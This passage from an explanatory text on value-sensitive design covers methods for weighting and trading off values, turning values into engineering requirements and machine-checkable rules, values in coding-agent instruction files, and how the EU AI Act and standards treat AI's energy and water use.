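A ranking doesn't record whether low energy use came a close third or a distant one. The best-worst method (BWM) does, by giving each value a weight. Van de Kaa, Rezaei and colleagues (2019), in *How to Weigh Values in Value Sensitive Design*, describe it in five steps:

1. The expert settles on a list of values.
2. She picks the most important ("best") and the least important ("worst").
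3. She rates how much more important the best value is than each of the others, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important).
4. She rates on the same scale how much more important each value is than the worst.
5. A computer finds the weights that fit these ratings most closely.

In symbols, *a*<sub>Bj</sub> is the rating of the best value over value *j*, and *a*<sub>jW</sub> is the rating of *j* over the worst. The computer looks for weights *w* that add up to 1 and make ξ as small as possible, subject to

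|*w*<sub>B</sub> − *a*<sub>Bj</sub>*w*<sub>j</sub>| ≤ ξ and |*w*<sub>j</sub> − *a*<sub>jW</sub>*w*<sub>W</sub>| ≤ ξ for every *j*.

Suppose one of the shop's representatives rates privacy as twice as important as helpfulness, and helpfulness as three times as important as low energy use. To be consistent, she has to rate privacy as six times as important as low energy use. If she does, the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and ξ is zero. If she instead rates helpfulness as five times as important as low energy use and keeps her other ratings, no weights fit all three ratings exactly. The best fit is 0.58, 0.33 and 0.08, with a ξ of 0.08, which shows the team that her answers are slightly inconsistent.

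BWM is also economical. With eight values it takes 13 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair takes 28.

The consistency check shows only whether an expert's judgments are consistent with each other. An expert who gives the river almost no weight can still be perfectly consistent, and the check can't detect a value missing from the list.

Van de Kaa and colleagues applied BWM to smart electricity meters, which privacy concerns had delayed in the Netherlands by several years. The researchers took values from the literature, checked them with three experts, and sorted them into lists for political, market and household acceptance. Ten other experts then rated the values, trying to answer as the general public would. Their ratings were quite consistent, with an average ξ below 0.06 for each list.

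Environmental sustainability had a weight of 0.150 in the political list, second only to privacy among eight values. In the household list its weight was 0.080, which ranked eighth of nine. The market list didn't include it, so its weight there was zero before anyone gave a rating. The experts were the same in each case, so the environment's weight depended on whose acceptance they were imagining and which values the researchers had listed.

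These weights describe what would make people accept a meter, not how important each value is. If the public would accept a wasteful meter, an accurate estimate of acceptance would give the environment a low weight. The experts were mostly managers, advisers and doctoral students whose work concerned meters and energy customers. Van de Kaa and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept rather than a basis for policy. They doubt that adding up individuals' values yields the values of a society, and ask whether values can capture concerns that have no living stakeholder, such as justice between generations.

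The choice of weighting technique may matter less than the choice of experts. *Does technique matter*, a pilot study, compared five techniques, most of them with 15 respondents. The average overall score for the option under review was between 45 and 47 per cent of the maximum with every technique, though the groups were too small to rule out moderate differences between techniques. Individual scores varied far more, from 38 to 59 per cent when respondents compared criteria in pairs. Because of this variation, a team that relies on one Value Lead's weights should check them against someone else's.

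### Putting a price on everything

Cost-benefit analysis goes further than weights by expressing every effect in money. Suppose tracking saves the shop's customers 1,000 hours of waiting a year, worth €15 an hour, but uses 20,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, each of which does 10 cents' worth of damage to the environment. The benefit is €15,000 and the damage €2,000, so tracking has a net benefit of €13,000 a year. The result would change only if the damage were valued at more than 75 cents per kilowatt-hour.

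The analyst still has to put a price on privacy. If each of 2,000 customers would pay €2 a year to stop the shop from tracking them, the loss of privacy costs €4,000 a year and tracking is still worthwhile. If the shop instead asks how much compensation they would want, they might say €10 each, or €20,000 in total, and tracking is no longer worthwhile. When asked about a piece of nature, people likewise tend to demand more to give it up than they would pay to keep it. The analyst has to choose between the two questions based on whether customers already have a right to privacy or have to buy it from the shop.

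Cost-benefit analyses leave some effects unpriced. In 1959 the economist Jan Tinbergen analysed the costs and benefits of a Dutch plan that included damming the Eastern Scheldt, a tidal estuary. He discussed safety from floods but treated it as something money couldn't measure, so readers can see that it is missing from the total. He also left out ecology, but without any discussion that would alert readers to the omission.

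### Values without a common unit

A deeper objection is that some pairs of values are incommensurable, meaning no common unit measures both. Someone who would betray a friend for enough money arguably doesn't understand friendship. Psychologists call such exchanges taboo trade-offs, and people may see selling the last salmon in a river as another example.

Some options can be compared even when the values involved have no common unit. For example, saving one kilowatt-hour clearly doesn't justify publishing every customer's movements. Closer cases are harder. *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* gives the example of two nuclear reactors, one scoring 8 for security and 4 for sustainability, the other 3 and 9. Neither seems better overall, but they don't seem exactly equal either. If they were equal, raising the 9 to 9.1 would make the second reactor the better choice, and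 few people would think it does. The philosopher Ruth Chang describes such options as "on a par".

Chang advises people who have run out of reasons to stop looking for a hidden fact that makes one option better. They can instead commit themselves to an option, which gives them a new reason to choose it, much as a promise creates a reason to keep it. The paper extends this to groups, so a town might commit itself to being green and choose the sustainable reactor on that basis. Commitment can't justify an option that ordinary reasons have already ruled out, so a company can't use it to justify anything it likes.

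Somebody still has to make the commitment for the group. The paper suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the people affected by the design should make it. If a news feed mainly affects its users, each user could choose the algorithm, and if it affects the whole of society, the government might decide. This is sensible for people living now, but it fails for fish and for people born in 2090, who bear the effects and can't commit to anything. Dobbe and colleagues add that weighing options on a par becomes political once several stakeholders are involved, because they differ in their interests and power. Parity explains why a team may find no correct ranking, but when the team commits to an option, the strongest party may well make the choice.

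### Minimum standards

A threshold protects a value without requiring the team to decide how much of another value would make up for its loss. The team sets a minimum for each value, rejects every design that falls short, and weighs gains and losses only among the rest. Van de Kaa and colleagues suggest combining the methods in this way, using BWM to compare the remaining designs. For instance, a shop could require that the app never sells location data and uses no more than 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year.

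The search for a coolant to replace a refrigerator gas that destroyed the ozone layer shows how much depends on where engineers set the minimum for each value. They set limits for toxicity, flammability and how long a gas stays in the atmosphere, and among the main candidates only HFC-134a met them all. Environmental groups thought the atmospheric limit was too lenient, since HFC-134a contributes strongly to global warming. Greenpeace persuaded a former East German manufacturer to use a flammable coolant instead. The manufacturer's refrigerator passed a safety inspection, and other European companies followed.

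Engineers had first taken safety to mean that the coolant doesn't burn. They now took it to mean that the refrigerator as a whole is unlikely to explode, a standard it can meet even with a small amount of flammable gas. This is respecification, which means finding another reasonable interpretation of a value that removes the conflict. The change helped the climate with little or no loss of safety. Manufacturers reconsidered the limit they had accepted only because an outside organisation got them to.

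Thresholds can be crude. An app that used 10,100 kilowatt-hours would fail the shop's test even if it halved every customer's waiting time. Strict minimums on each value may also rule out every design, in which case the team has to relax a minimum or abandon the project.

For a river, thresholds have an advantage over votes and weights because a biologist can estimate how low the water can fall before trout start to die. The deciding number can then come from evidence about the river, whereas no measurement can establish how many seats the trout should have in a vote. People still have to judge that the trout are worth keeping, and there may be no natural limit to use as a threshold. The climate, for example, has no point at which one shop's electricity use suddenly becomes harmful, so people would also have to judge what the app's fair share is.

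### Does VBE avoid trade-offs?

Spiekermann and Winkler write that VBE ranks core values rather than treating them as trade-offs, and that the ranking sets development priorities. Whether this avoids trade-offs depends on what a ranking means.

Ranking one value above another could mean strict priority, where the lower value only breaks ties. If privacy came first, the shop would have to reject any use of location data, however brief. This is still a trade-off, and an extreme one, because no amount of help to customers could make up for even the smallest loss of privacy.

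The ranking could also mean that the team works on privacy first and gives it more time and money. This reading fits Spiekermann and Winkler's description better, and often no trade-off is necessary. The app can explain clearly what it does with people's data and also have a large green button for calling an assistant. Many apparent conflicts probably disappear once the team works out the details.

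But suppose the privacy requirement is that a customer's location never leaves her phone, and the helpfulness requirement is that staff find her within a minute. Staff can't find her that quickly without her location. The team can use the ranking to decide which requirement to protect, but not how far to relax the other or whether a small exception to the higher one would be acceptable. A reasonable team might trade a little privacy for help by sending her location only when she presses the button and deleting it after five minutes.

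VBE can postpone the trade-off but cannot always avoid it. The leaders and representatives agree on the ranking, and the team makes the trade-off later, perhaps without them, when it writes requirements. The value register could show the trade-off if the team linked the five-minute rule to both values and recorded how much of each it had given up. Spiekermann and Winkler seem to accept something like a threshold themselves, because their legal check requires enough privacy for the app to comply with the law.

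Ranking values rather than trading them off still has some merit. A cost-benefit analysis combines a loss of privacy with everything else in a single total, whereas a ranking keeps it as a separate item that someone has to answer for. People who find it offensive to price a value may also be more willing to rank it.

A fixed limit protects an environmental value near the bottom of the list much better than a rank does. If low energy use ranks third, behind privacy and helpfulness, the ranking lets the team add any number of servers to meet every requirement for those two values. A maximum of 10,000 kilowatt-hours would limit the number of servers wherever low energy use ranked.

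### Designing the conflict away

The best outcome is a design that makes it unnecessary to choose between conflicting values. TU Delft's *Dilemma of Moral Overload*, a web lecture, describes engineers who want to make the world safer and more sustainable, create jobs, protect privacy, prevent terrorism and secure a good life for future generations, but can't do all of this at once. The lecture calls this moral overload. The philosophers Jeroen van den Hoven, Gert-Jan Lokhorst and Ibo van de Poel argue that an unmet obligation leaves a duty to change the world so that people can meet all their obligations in future, and that new technology is one way to do this.

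The Eastern Scheldt, an estuary in the Netherlands, is an example of a conflict between safety and ecology. After a flood killed more than 1,800 people in the country in 1953, the government planned to close the estuary with a dam. Environmentalists and fishermen objected that a dam would keep out the tides and salt water on which the estuary's wildlife depended. They wanted higher dikes instead, which would probably have been less safe. In 1972 a group of students proposed a barrier that normally stays open and closes only when a flood threatens. This design kept most of the dam's safety and most of the estuary's ecology.

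The shop could similarly put a call button on every clothes rail, so that staff know where a customer is only when she asks for help. The buttons would need hardly any electricity and no record of her movements. They would do well on all three values, so the twenty representatives would no longer need to agree on a ranking.

*Safe by Design Regulation for Academic Experimentation and Value Conflicts* argues that new technology can resolve a conflict between values only when the limits of current technology are the sole cause. If one group wants a shop to know nothing about its customers and another wants it to know everything, no invention will satisfy both. New technology can also take too long. Biofuels made from crops reduce emissions, which benefits future people, but compete with food, which harms poor people now. Fuel from algae might avoid the conflict, but the paper on parity notes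 that researchers were still working on it.

The same paper describes respecifying the biofuel problem by changing "no competition with food" to as little competition as possible. This allows a compromise, but unlike the refrigerator case, it weakens one of the values. A team short of time will be tempted to weaken the value with the fewest defenders in the room, which is often an environmental value such as protecting a river.

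Earlier decisions create some conflicts. *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic* observes that governments faced harder choices during the pandemic because they had previously cut health budgets. It also warns that some supposed dilemmas are false, because a creative solution exists. A company that builds a data centre beside a river that runs low every August will eventually have to choose between serving its customers and leaving enough water for the fish. Building on a wetter site would have avoided that conflict, so teams should look for such alternatives before they start ranking values.

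### Conflicts that software detects and negotiates

All these methods assume that people settle a conflict before the system goes into use. Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* that this is often too early. Their example is a drone that monitors the environment. More frequent flights produce better data but disturb wildlife and intrude on people who live nearby. The acceptable level of disturbance may depend on the season, so a rule that is fine in October could be harmful when birds are nesting.

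Researchers can already check rules written in advance for contradictions, for example in the formal language SLEEC. Autili and colleagues want the drone to detect new conflicts in flight and negotiate a solution. It would balance the preferences of its operators, residents and others within fixed limits set by the law and safety rules. Designers would specify how the drone learns and updates these preferences instead of setting them permanently. It would also keep a record of its reasons for auditors.

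The proposal could help wildlife in one respect, because a drone with a camera can back away when it detects a flock taking off, whereas the people at a workshop months earlier could only guess how the birds would react. If the designers had already decided that a startled flock is a reason for the drone to leave, no one would have to represent the birds' interests at that moment.

Negotiation is less promising for the values of society and the environment. Existing software mostly negotiates about prices and resources, and it assumes that each party can say what it wants in comparable terms. Autili and colleagues want such software to handle privacy and sustainability without reducing them to a single score. Their list of open questions includes how to do this and how to account for affected parties who cannot take part.

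The outcome of a negotiation also depends on what happens if it fails. If the drone flies as planned whenever the parties can't agree, the operator has little reason to compromise, and the birds' proxy has nothing to withhold. If it stays on the ground until they agree, the proxy has much more bargaining power. Designers must choose this default before the software starts negotiating, and it can decide the result, as the number of seats for nature can. Autili and colleagues present a research agenda rather than a working system, so nobody has yet shown how a drone would bargain on behalf of birds.

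## Evidence on turning values into engineering requirements

Even after a team has settled its conflicts and ranked the river near the top of its list, the river's interest can still be lost when someone writes the data centre's requirements. Few studies have followed a value through this stage, and most of these studies are small.

### The value hierarchy

The usual tool is the value hierarchy, which the philosopher Ibo van de Poel published in 2013. It has a value at the top, then norms, which are properties or capabilities the technology should have to support that value, and then design requirements that engineers can implement. *Designing for human rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020) illustrates the hierarchy with privacy. In a particular context, stakeholders might take privacy to mean informed consent, confidentiality and a right to erasure. Informed consent then leads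 to a requirement that users opt in, and confidentiality to a requirement for homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data while they stay encrypted.

Read upwards, each element exists for the sake of the one above it. Aizenberg and van den Hoven list four forms that this relation can take, and all four could occur in a hierarchy for a data centre on a river:

- A limit on pumping is a means to keeping the river alive.
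- Cooler waste water is a goal that contributes to the same end.
- A water meter saves no water, but it enables the operator to keep to the limit.
- Dropping a contract clause that forbids slower service during a drought removes an obstacle.

Read downwards, the steps are not deductions. If every pump needs a safety switch and this is a pump, it follows that this needs a safety switch. Nothing similar leads from "the river matters" to a number of litres. Several norms are reasonable readings of the value, and each leads to a different requirement:

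| Norm | Possible requirement | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Trout survive the summer | No pumping when the flow falls below a set level | The temperature of the water that flows back |
| The water stays cool | Water returns at most 2°C warmer than it left | How much water evaporates on the way |
| People can go on swimming | No pumping near the bathing place in summer | Anything that swimmers don't notice |
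| The river stays as it was | No use of river water at all | The power station that supplies extra electricity |

A biologist can find out whether low or warm water kills more trout, but not whether the river matters for its trout or its swimmers. Setting the requirement takes more judgement, because someone has to choose a minimum water level and the period over which to measure it. If the team picks a monthly average, the operator can nearly empty the river during one dry week and still comply.

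Aizenberg and van den Hoven consider this openness useful because the hierarchy gives people something specific to argue about. The biologist can point to the diagram and object that it has no branch for temperature. However, the diagram contains only the branches that somebody drew, and Aizenberg and van den Hoven's example of a care robot shows how easily a branch can be left out. A robot that lifts patients out of bed can meet every requirement about angle and speed. But when a nurse does the lifting, the nurse and patient also get to know each other, which makes the patient more likely to be honest about symptoms. A team that derived its requirements from the task of lifting would miss this benefit.

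The choice of top-level values also matters. Aizenberg and van den Hoven start from dignity, freedom, equality and solidarity, the four values behind the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter also covers environmental protection, but a team has to fit it under one of these four values.

In *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, Umbrello and van de Poel (2021) distinguish between values that a design should promote and values that it should respect. The first usually become criteria to meet as far as possible, such as "use as little river water as you can". The second become constraints, such as "never pump the river below this level", which work like any other minimum standard.

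### Rules that a computer can check

Some researchers write the requirements in a form that software can check for contradictions. SLEEC, a language for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules, uses sentences of the form "when this happens, then do that", with optional exceptions and deadlines. One rule might require a health monitor to alert a caregiver when a high-risk patient asks it to stop. Another might forbid the alert unless the patient has agreed to it. Each rule is sensible by itself, but the monitor can't follow both when a high-risk patient who hasn't agreed to the alert asks it to stop.

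Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, connect such rules to the values behind them. Their method has four activities:

1. The team elicits what the system should do, which values it should uphold and when it should adapt.
2. It records all of these as goals and breaks the goals down into tasks. The entry for a value names its source, such as a law, and something concrete that stands in for it.
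3. Software translates the goals and tasks into SLEEC rules and searches them for conflicts.
4. People negotiate a solution to each conflict and revise the goals.

Researchers tried the method on a network of body sensors that tracks a patient's vital signs, using consent to represent the value of autonomy. Patients could agree to full monitoring and later reduce it to partial monitoring. The software found that the system would deadlock if a patient changed her mind while it was tracking her outdoors, because one rule required it to stop the tracking and another required it to continue.

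Two requirements experts and the engineer responsible for the system then met to resolve the conflict. The engineer explained that switching off the sensors would compromise the whole system. The three agreed to anonymize the data and change how the sensors transmit it. They also deleted the requirement restricting outdoor tracking after a change of consent.

Silva Junior and colleagues count this as a success, and in one respect it is, because without the software people might not have noticed the conflict until a patient was out for a walk. But a patient who withdraws consent probably wants the sensors to stop measuring her, and under the new policy they continue. No patient took part in the negotiation, although the value at stake was the patient's autonomy. The paper itself recommends involving non-technical stakeholders in such decisions.

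Even a formal statement of a goal can change its meaning, as the consent goal shows. In words, the goal is to monitor only the vital signs the patient has authorised. The published formula forbids unauthorised monitoring when the patient's consent status is "full". Taken literally, it imposes no restriction when consent is partial, which is when a restriction matters most. Other rules in the model may cover that case. A consistency checker wouldn't flag the formula either way, because a rule that is too weak doesn't contradict other rules.

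For the same reason, the checker can't detect a missing value, and neither can the consistency check in the best-worst method. The evaluation is also preliminary. It involved one system and one meeting of three people, and it didn't compare the method with an ordinary review by the same three people.

### Good software that misses the value

In *Design Requirements for Value-Critical Systems*, a workshop paper from June 2026, Herrmann, Schmid and colleagues explain why existing quality checks don't ensure that a system fits its stakeholders' values. A value-critical system, such as a credit-scoring service, is one whose design, operation and acceptance depend on that fit. An international standard for software quality already covers attributes such as security and safety. Herrmann and colleagues point out that these attributes are means of supporting values such as privacy and health, and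 that a system can have the attributes without upholding the values. For example, designers may simplify a screen to make it more accessible and remove information that some disabled users rely on.

According to one conceptual analysis, designers should represent values explicitly, trace them through the system, negotiate trade-offs, judge the system by how it behaves, and keep revising all of this after release. The analysis doesn't test whether teams that follow this advice build better systems.

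Herrmann and colleagues want teams to judge a system's behaviour by combining measurements with surveys or interviews, because stakeholders are best placed to confirm whether the system serves their values. This is the paper's most useful advice for people and its least useful for nature. A borrower can tell an interviewer that a loan refusal felt arbitrary even if the fairness statistics look fine. Teams can't interview trout, so either the measurements have to be right the first time or a proxy has to notice that they are wrong.

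### Values in instruction files for coding agents

AI agents now write a good deal of software, and developers give them standing instructions in files stored alongside the code. The most common format, AGENTS.md, is used in more than 60,000 open-source projects. Treude, Baltes and Cheong (2026), in *Operationalizing Ethics for AI Agents*, looked for values in such files. They used a code search and ChatGPT's web search to find projects whose files might contain ethical guidance, read 25 of them, and picked six as illustrations.

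The six differ greatly in how much an agent could do with them. One file contains an instruction to follow all guidelines for ethical AI, which leaves open what the agent should do differently. Another takes fairness all the way down the hierarchy to a test that a machine can run. It includes an instruction to test software for bias, with a list of names to use, including John Smith, José García and Lakshmi Patel. If equally qualified people get different results under different names, there is a problem.

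One of the six files lists environmental sustainability, defined as using less data and battery power. This is specific enough to affect the code, but it concerns users' devices, not the electricity the agent consumes while writing the software. Another file instructs the agent to avoid moral lectures and unsolicited opinions. Many developers will sympathise, but an agent that follows this instruction might also fail to mention that a feature is wasteful.

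The researchers searched for projects with ethical content and then chose varied examples, so the share of files that mention the environment is probably far lower than one in six in ordinary projects. A larger study of 2,303 instruction files, cited by Treude and colleagues, found mostly build commands, implementation details and descriptions of the software's structure. Even security and performance were rare. Nobody has yet counted values across a representative sample, and Treude and colleagues leave for future work whether agents obey such instructions at all.

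Developers can also change these files without any stakeholder elicitation. One can add a line about fairness or water in a minute, and another can delete it as quickly. This could suit a diffuse interest, since one person who cares can add it, but nothing protects the line afterwards unless the project's other developers care too.

### How requirements and values come apart

A clear requirement can still fail to serve the value behind it, most simply when people work only to meet the measure. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests because their software recognised the test and cleaned the exhaust properly only then. Herrmann and colleagues cite the scandal as a case of engineers deliberately building software to hide environmental damage.

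A data centre could meet a limit on litres of water per thousand queries without helping the river it draws from, even if nobody cheats. The operator could replace evaporative cooling with electric chillers, which use less water on site but more electricity. If the power station draws its cooling water from the same river, the trout may gain nothing. The chatbot could also give three short replies instead of one long one. Water use per query would fall, but people would get the same answers from the same total amount of water.

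Machine learning systems can learn to violate a value that their designers built in, a problem older engineering didn't have. Umbrello and van de Poel imagine a tax office that trains a neural network to pick out returns for inspection. Its designers value freedom from bias, so they exclude ethnicity from the data, along with postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The network might still learn a biased pattern from past inspectors' decisions or from an unsuspected combination of variables. The system would then no longer embody the value, even though the designers had met the requirement about inputs. Umbrello and van de Poel call this "disembodying" a value, and they add that people may be unable to detect it by inspecting the network.

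A river could be harmed in the same way. A controller that learns to reduce a data centre's electricity bill may come to rely on evaporative cooling because it is cheap, and so use more water on hot days, when the river is lowest. Umbrello and van de Poel propose training the system on the neglected value as well as its main task, introducing it in small trials that gradually grow, and monitoring it for as long as it is in use. These steps would probably reveal the controller's increased water use, provided that somebody had decided to monitor water.

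Values and circumstances also change after release. In April 2020, Germany's public health institute asked citizens to donate health data through an app and stressed that this was voluntary. Critics warned that employers or transport companies might later insist on such apps. People would then have lost the choice, even though the software still let them decline. With nature, the change is more often in people's values. Autili and colleagues note that the disturbance to wildlife people will accept from their monitoring drone may shift with conservation priorities, and that such preferences may never yield a clear line between pass and fail. A team can at least set a date to review each requirement.

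Most AI products also come from several companies. When a town offers its residents a chatbot, one firm may have trained the model, another built the application and a third supplied the servers. The town may have promised to protect the river, but only the third firm knows how much water the servers use, and it made no promise to the town. Herrmann and colleagues list unclear responsibility among the reasons ethical principles fail to reach working systems. Whether a requirement in the town's value register has any effect depends on how well the contract passes it on to the firm that has to meet it.

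Finally, there is no accepted test of whether a system is ethical, and even a single value such as fairness can have conflicting tests. Suppose 10 of every 100 tax returns in one district are fraudulent and 20 of every 100 in another. A network that flagged every fraudulent return and no others would flag returns twice as often in the second district. It would pass a test that requires equal accuracy across districts but fail one that requires equal flagging rates. An auditor can verify that a company followed IEEE 7000 and that its system meets its own requirements, but deciding whether those were the right requirements again takes judgement.

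### Harm that no single system causes

These problems affect society and the environment most, because much of the harm to them builds up slowly, comes from many systems at once and falls outside the boundary that a design team draws. For example, if one employer's screening software wrongly rejects a job applicant, she can apply elsewhere, but if every employer in town licenses the same software, the same mistake may shut her out of all of them. Each employer can truthfully report an error rate of 2 per cent, and no employer's requirement covers which software the others use.

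Energy is easier to put into numbers. In August 2025 Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water. Suppose another company runs a chatbot with the same electricity use and adopts a requirement of at most 0.25 watt-hours per query. Its engineers then halve the electricity per query while use triples:

| | Before | After |
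|---|---|---|
| Electricity per query | 0.24 Wh | 0.12 Wh |
| Queries per day | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Electricity per day | 240 MWh | 360 MWh |
| Requirement of at most 0.25 Wh per query | Met | Met, with half to spare |

Halving the energy per query while tripling the number of queries raises total energy consumption by half (0.5 × 3 = 1.5). The register would show that the team met the environmental requirement twice over, even though the climate would be worse off.

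Efficiency still saved energy in this example, because three billion queries would have taken 720 megawatt-hours a day without the improvement. The improvement may have attracted some of the extra use, but people might have tripled their use anyway. Efficiency can also improve faster than use grows. Google reported that the energy per median prompt had fallen by a factor of 33 in a year, so use would have had to grow more than 33-fold for the total to rise. A limit per query doesn't show whether total consumption is rising or falling. For data centres as a whole, it is rising. *Energy and resource efficiency*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, cites the International Energy Agency's estimate that data centres took up to 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024 and its forecast that their demand will double by 2030.

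Capping one system's total energy use, the obvious repair, can increase the harm if users move to a less efficient competitor. With a cap of 240 megawatt-hours a day, the improved chatbot could answer two billion queries and would have to turn away the third billion. If those users went to a competitor that needed 0.3 watt-hours per query, the competitor would use another 300 megawatt-hours. The two companies would then consume 540 megawatt-hours, compared with 360 if the first company had no cap. Only a rule for both companies would avoid this.

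Measurements also depend on what is counted. The French company Mistral reported in July 2025 that a reply of about a page from its assistant used 45 millilitres of water, more than 170 times Google's figure. Much of the difference may come from the methods used. Google included the water that cools its data centres, while Mistral used a life-cycle analysis that also looks beyond the data centre. The same chatbot could therefore pass or fail a requirement of "at most one millilitre per query" depending on which method the team picked. Neither figure applies to an agent that works for hours on a single request. The ENS-PSL policy brief *Beyond the Energy Efficiency Directive* adds that technology companies still restrict access to data on what AI consumes.

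Some of AI's environmental effects don't show up in the company's own resource use. The European Environment Agency's *Artificial intelligence and sustainable consumption in Europe* reports that AI increasingly influences what people buy online and could reinforce wasteful consumption. A shopping assistant that persuades a million people to buy one more pair of shoes a year might do far more damage through the shoes than through the electricity it uses. To write a requirement about this, its designers would have to ask whether the assistant should increase sales, which is its purpose.

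### What the EU AI Act requires

Law can impose a requirement on every company, even if no stakeholder has asked for it. The EU AI Act does this for energy, but only to a limited extent. Providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, must include each model's energy consumption in their technical documentation. If they don't know it, they can estimate it from the computing resources they used.

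The Act requires providers to record a figure for energy use but sets no limit on it. The Green Software Foundation, which promotes low-carbon software, also criticises the Act for not requiring providers to measure carbon emissions, ignoring the manufacture of hardware, and setting no common method. The documentation goes to authorities, not to the public. Providers can also meet the energy requirement without recording their water use.

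The figure also may not have to include everyday use. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024), a legal analysis, describes the energy used to answer queries as previously unaddressed and proposes an interpretation of the Act that would bring it back within scope. If the Act does not cover this energy, neither the 240 nor the 360 megawatt-hours in the example would appear in the chatbot's documentation. The analysis also finds that the Act does not address indirect emissions from what people do with AI, which would include those from the shoes.

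A code of practice that industry, academics and civil society drew up to help providers comply may weaken the duty further. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* reports a complaint from a member of the European Parliament that the code seems to exempt providers from recording energy use in some circumstances. The Commission replied that it could judge the code only as a whole. The Ombudswoman opened an inquiry and asked for a first meeting by 20 March 2026. MLex's *EU lawmaker slams AI Act's code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'* reports similar criticism from the parliamentarian Sergey Lagodinsky.

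In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. It left the duty to document energy unchanged but changed the rules for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and medicine. According to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the main obligations for these systems now start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses listed in the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

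The amendments partly address divided responsibility. If a company turns another firm's system into a high-risk one, the original provider generally has to hand over technical documentation, disclose known weaknesses and give access for testing. Suppliers of models and components must agree in writing what information and help they will provide, and breaches can lead to fines. These duties help a hospital's software supplier find out how a model fails. But they cover only what a company needs to comply with the Act, so they don't give the town a right to its server firm's water figures.

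The EU AI Act places no environmental duty on providers of high-risk systems comparable to the one for general-purpose models. Hollanek, Pi and colleagues (2025) point out in *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* that the Act doesn't oblige these providers to monitor the environmental impact of development, but leaves this to voluntary codes of conduct. The relevant article, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, suggests that such codes cover "assessing and minimising the impact of AI systems on environmental sustainability", with clear objectives and indicators. The 2026 amendments changed this article only by asking officials to consider the needs of somewhat larger companies as well as small ones. The article also makes stakeholder participation in design voluntary, so a company can lawfully develop a high-risk system without consulting stakeholders or assessing the environmental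 impact.

Hollanek and colleagues try to fill the gap with a toolkit for companies that must comply with the Act. It includes ways to calculate a model's carbon footprint and an exercise in which the team redesigns its product, treating the environment as a user. They report that earlier toolkits consistently left out environmental sustainability and that people in industry seldom use such toolkits.

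### European standards for energy and resources

Technical standards could supply the common method that the Act lacks. The Act requires the Commission to request standards for reducing high-risk systems' consumption of energy "and of other resources" over their life cycle, and for developing general-purpose models efficiently (quoted in Arcep, 2025). A standard for high-risk systems could therefore include water. In its consultation response, Arcep, the French telecoms regulator, suggests that standards could set out a common framework for measuring AI's environmental impact.

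According to the Bundesnetzagentur's undated guide, the standards are not yet available, so there are no detailed rules for documenting energy and resource use. Standards for high-risk AI are late in general, and the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives this delay as one reason for the amendments. The Omnibus added a request for standards that help companies comply with the Act and product law together, but nothing further on energy.

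The Commission has sent mixed signals about measuring AI's energy use. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported from an internal document that the Commission had given lower priority to a method for estimating energy consumption. By April it was consulting on how to measure AI's energy use and emissions, alongside a rating scheme for data centres, according to *AI energy consumption and data centre rating under spotlight* (Jones, 2026). Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* adds that the work covers everyday use as well as training, and could lead to a label for energy and emissions. MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system* reports that the AI Act provides no legal basis for such a label.

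A label would let customers compare chatbots, and it might well lead companies to use less energy per query. If the label rated only energy per query, the chatbot in the example would get a better grade even as its total consumption rose. A rating for data centres could cover the whole site, whichever companies' models run there, which is closer to what matters for a river.

The Act's review clause, *Article 112*, requires the European Commission to report by 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, on progress with standards for the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models. The Commission must also assess whether further measures are needed, including binding ones. The clause refers to energy and development, so someone will have to raise water consumption and the everyday use of models.
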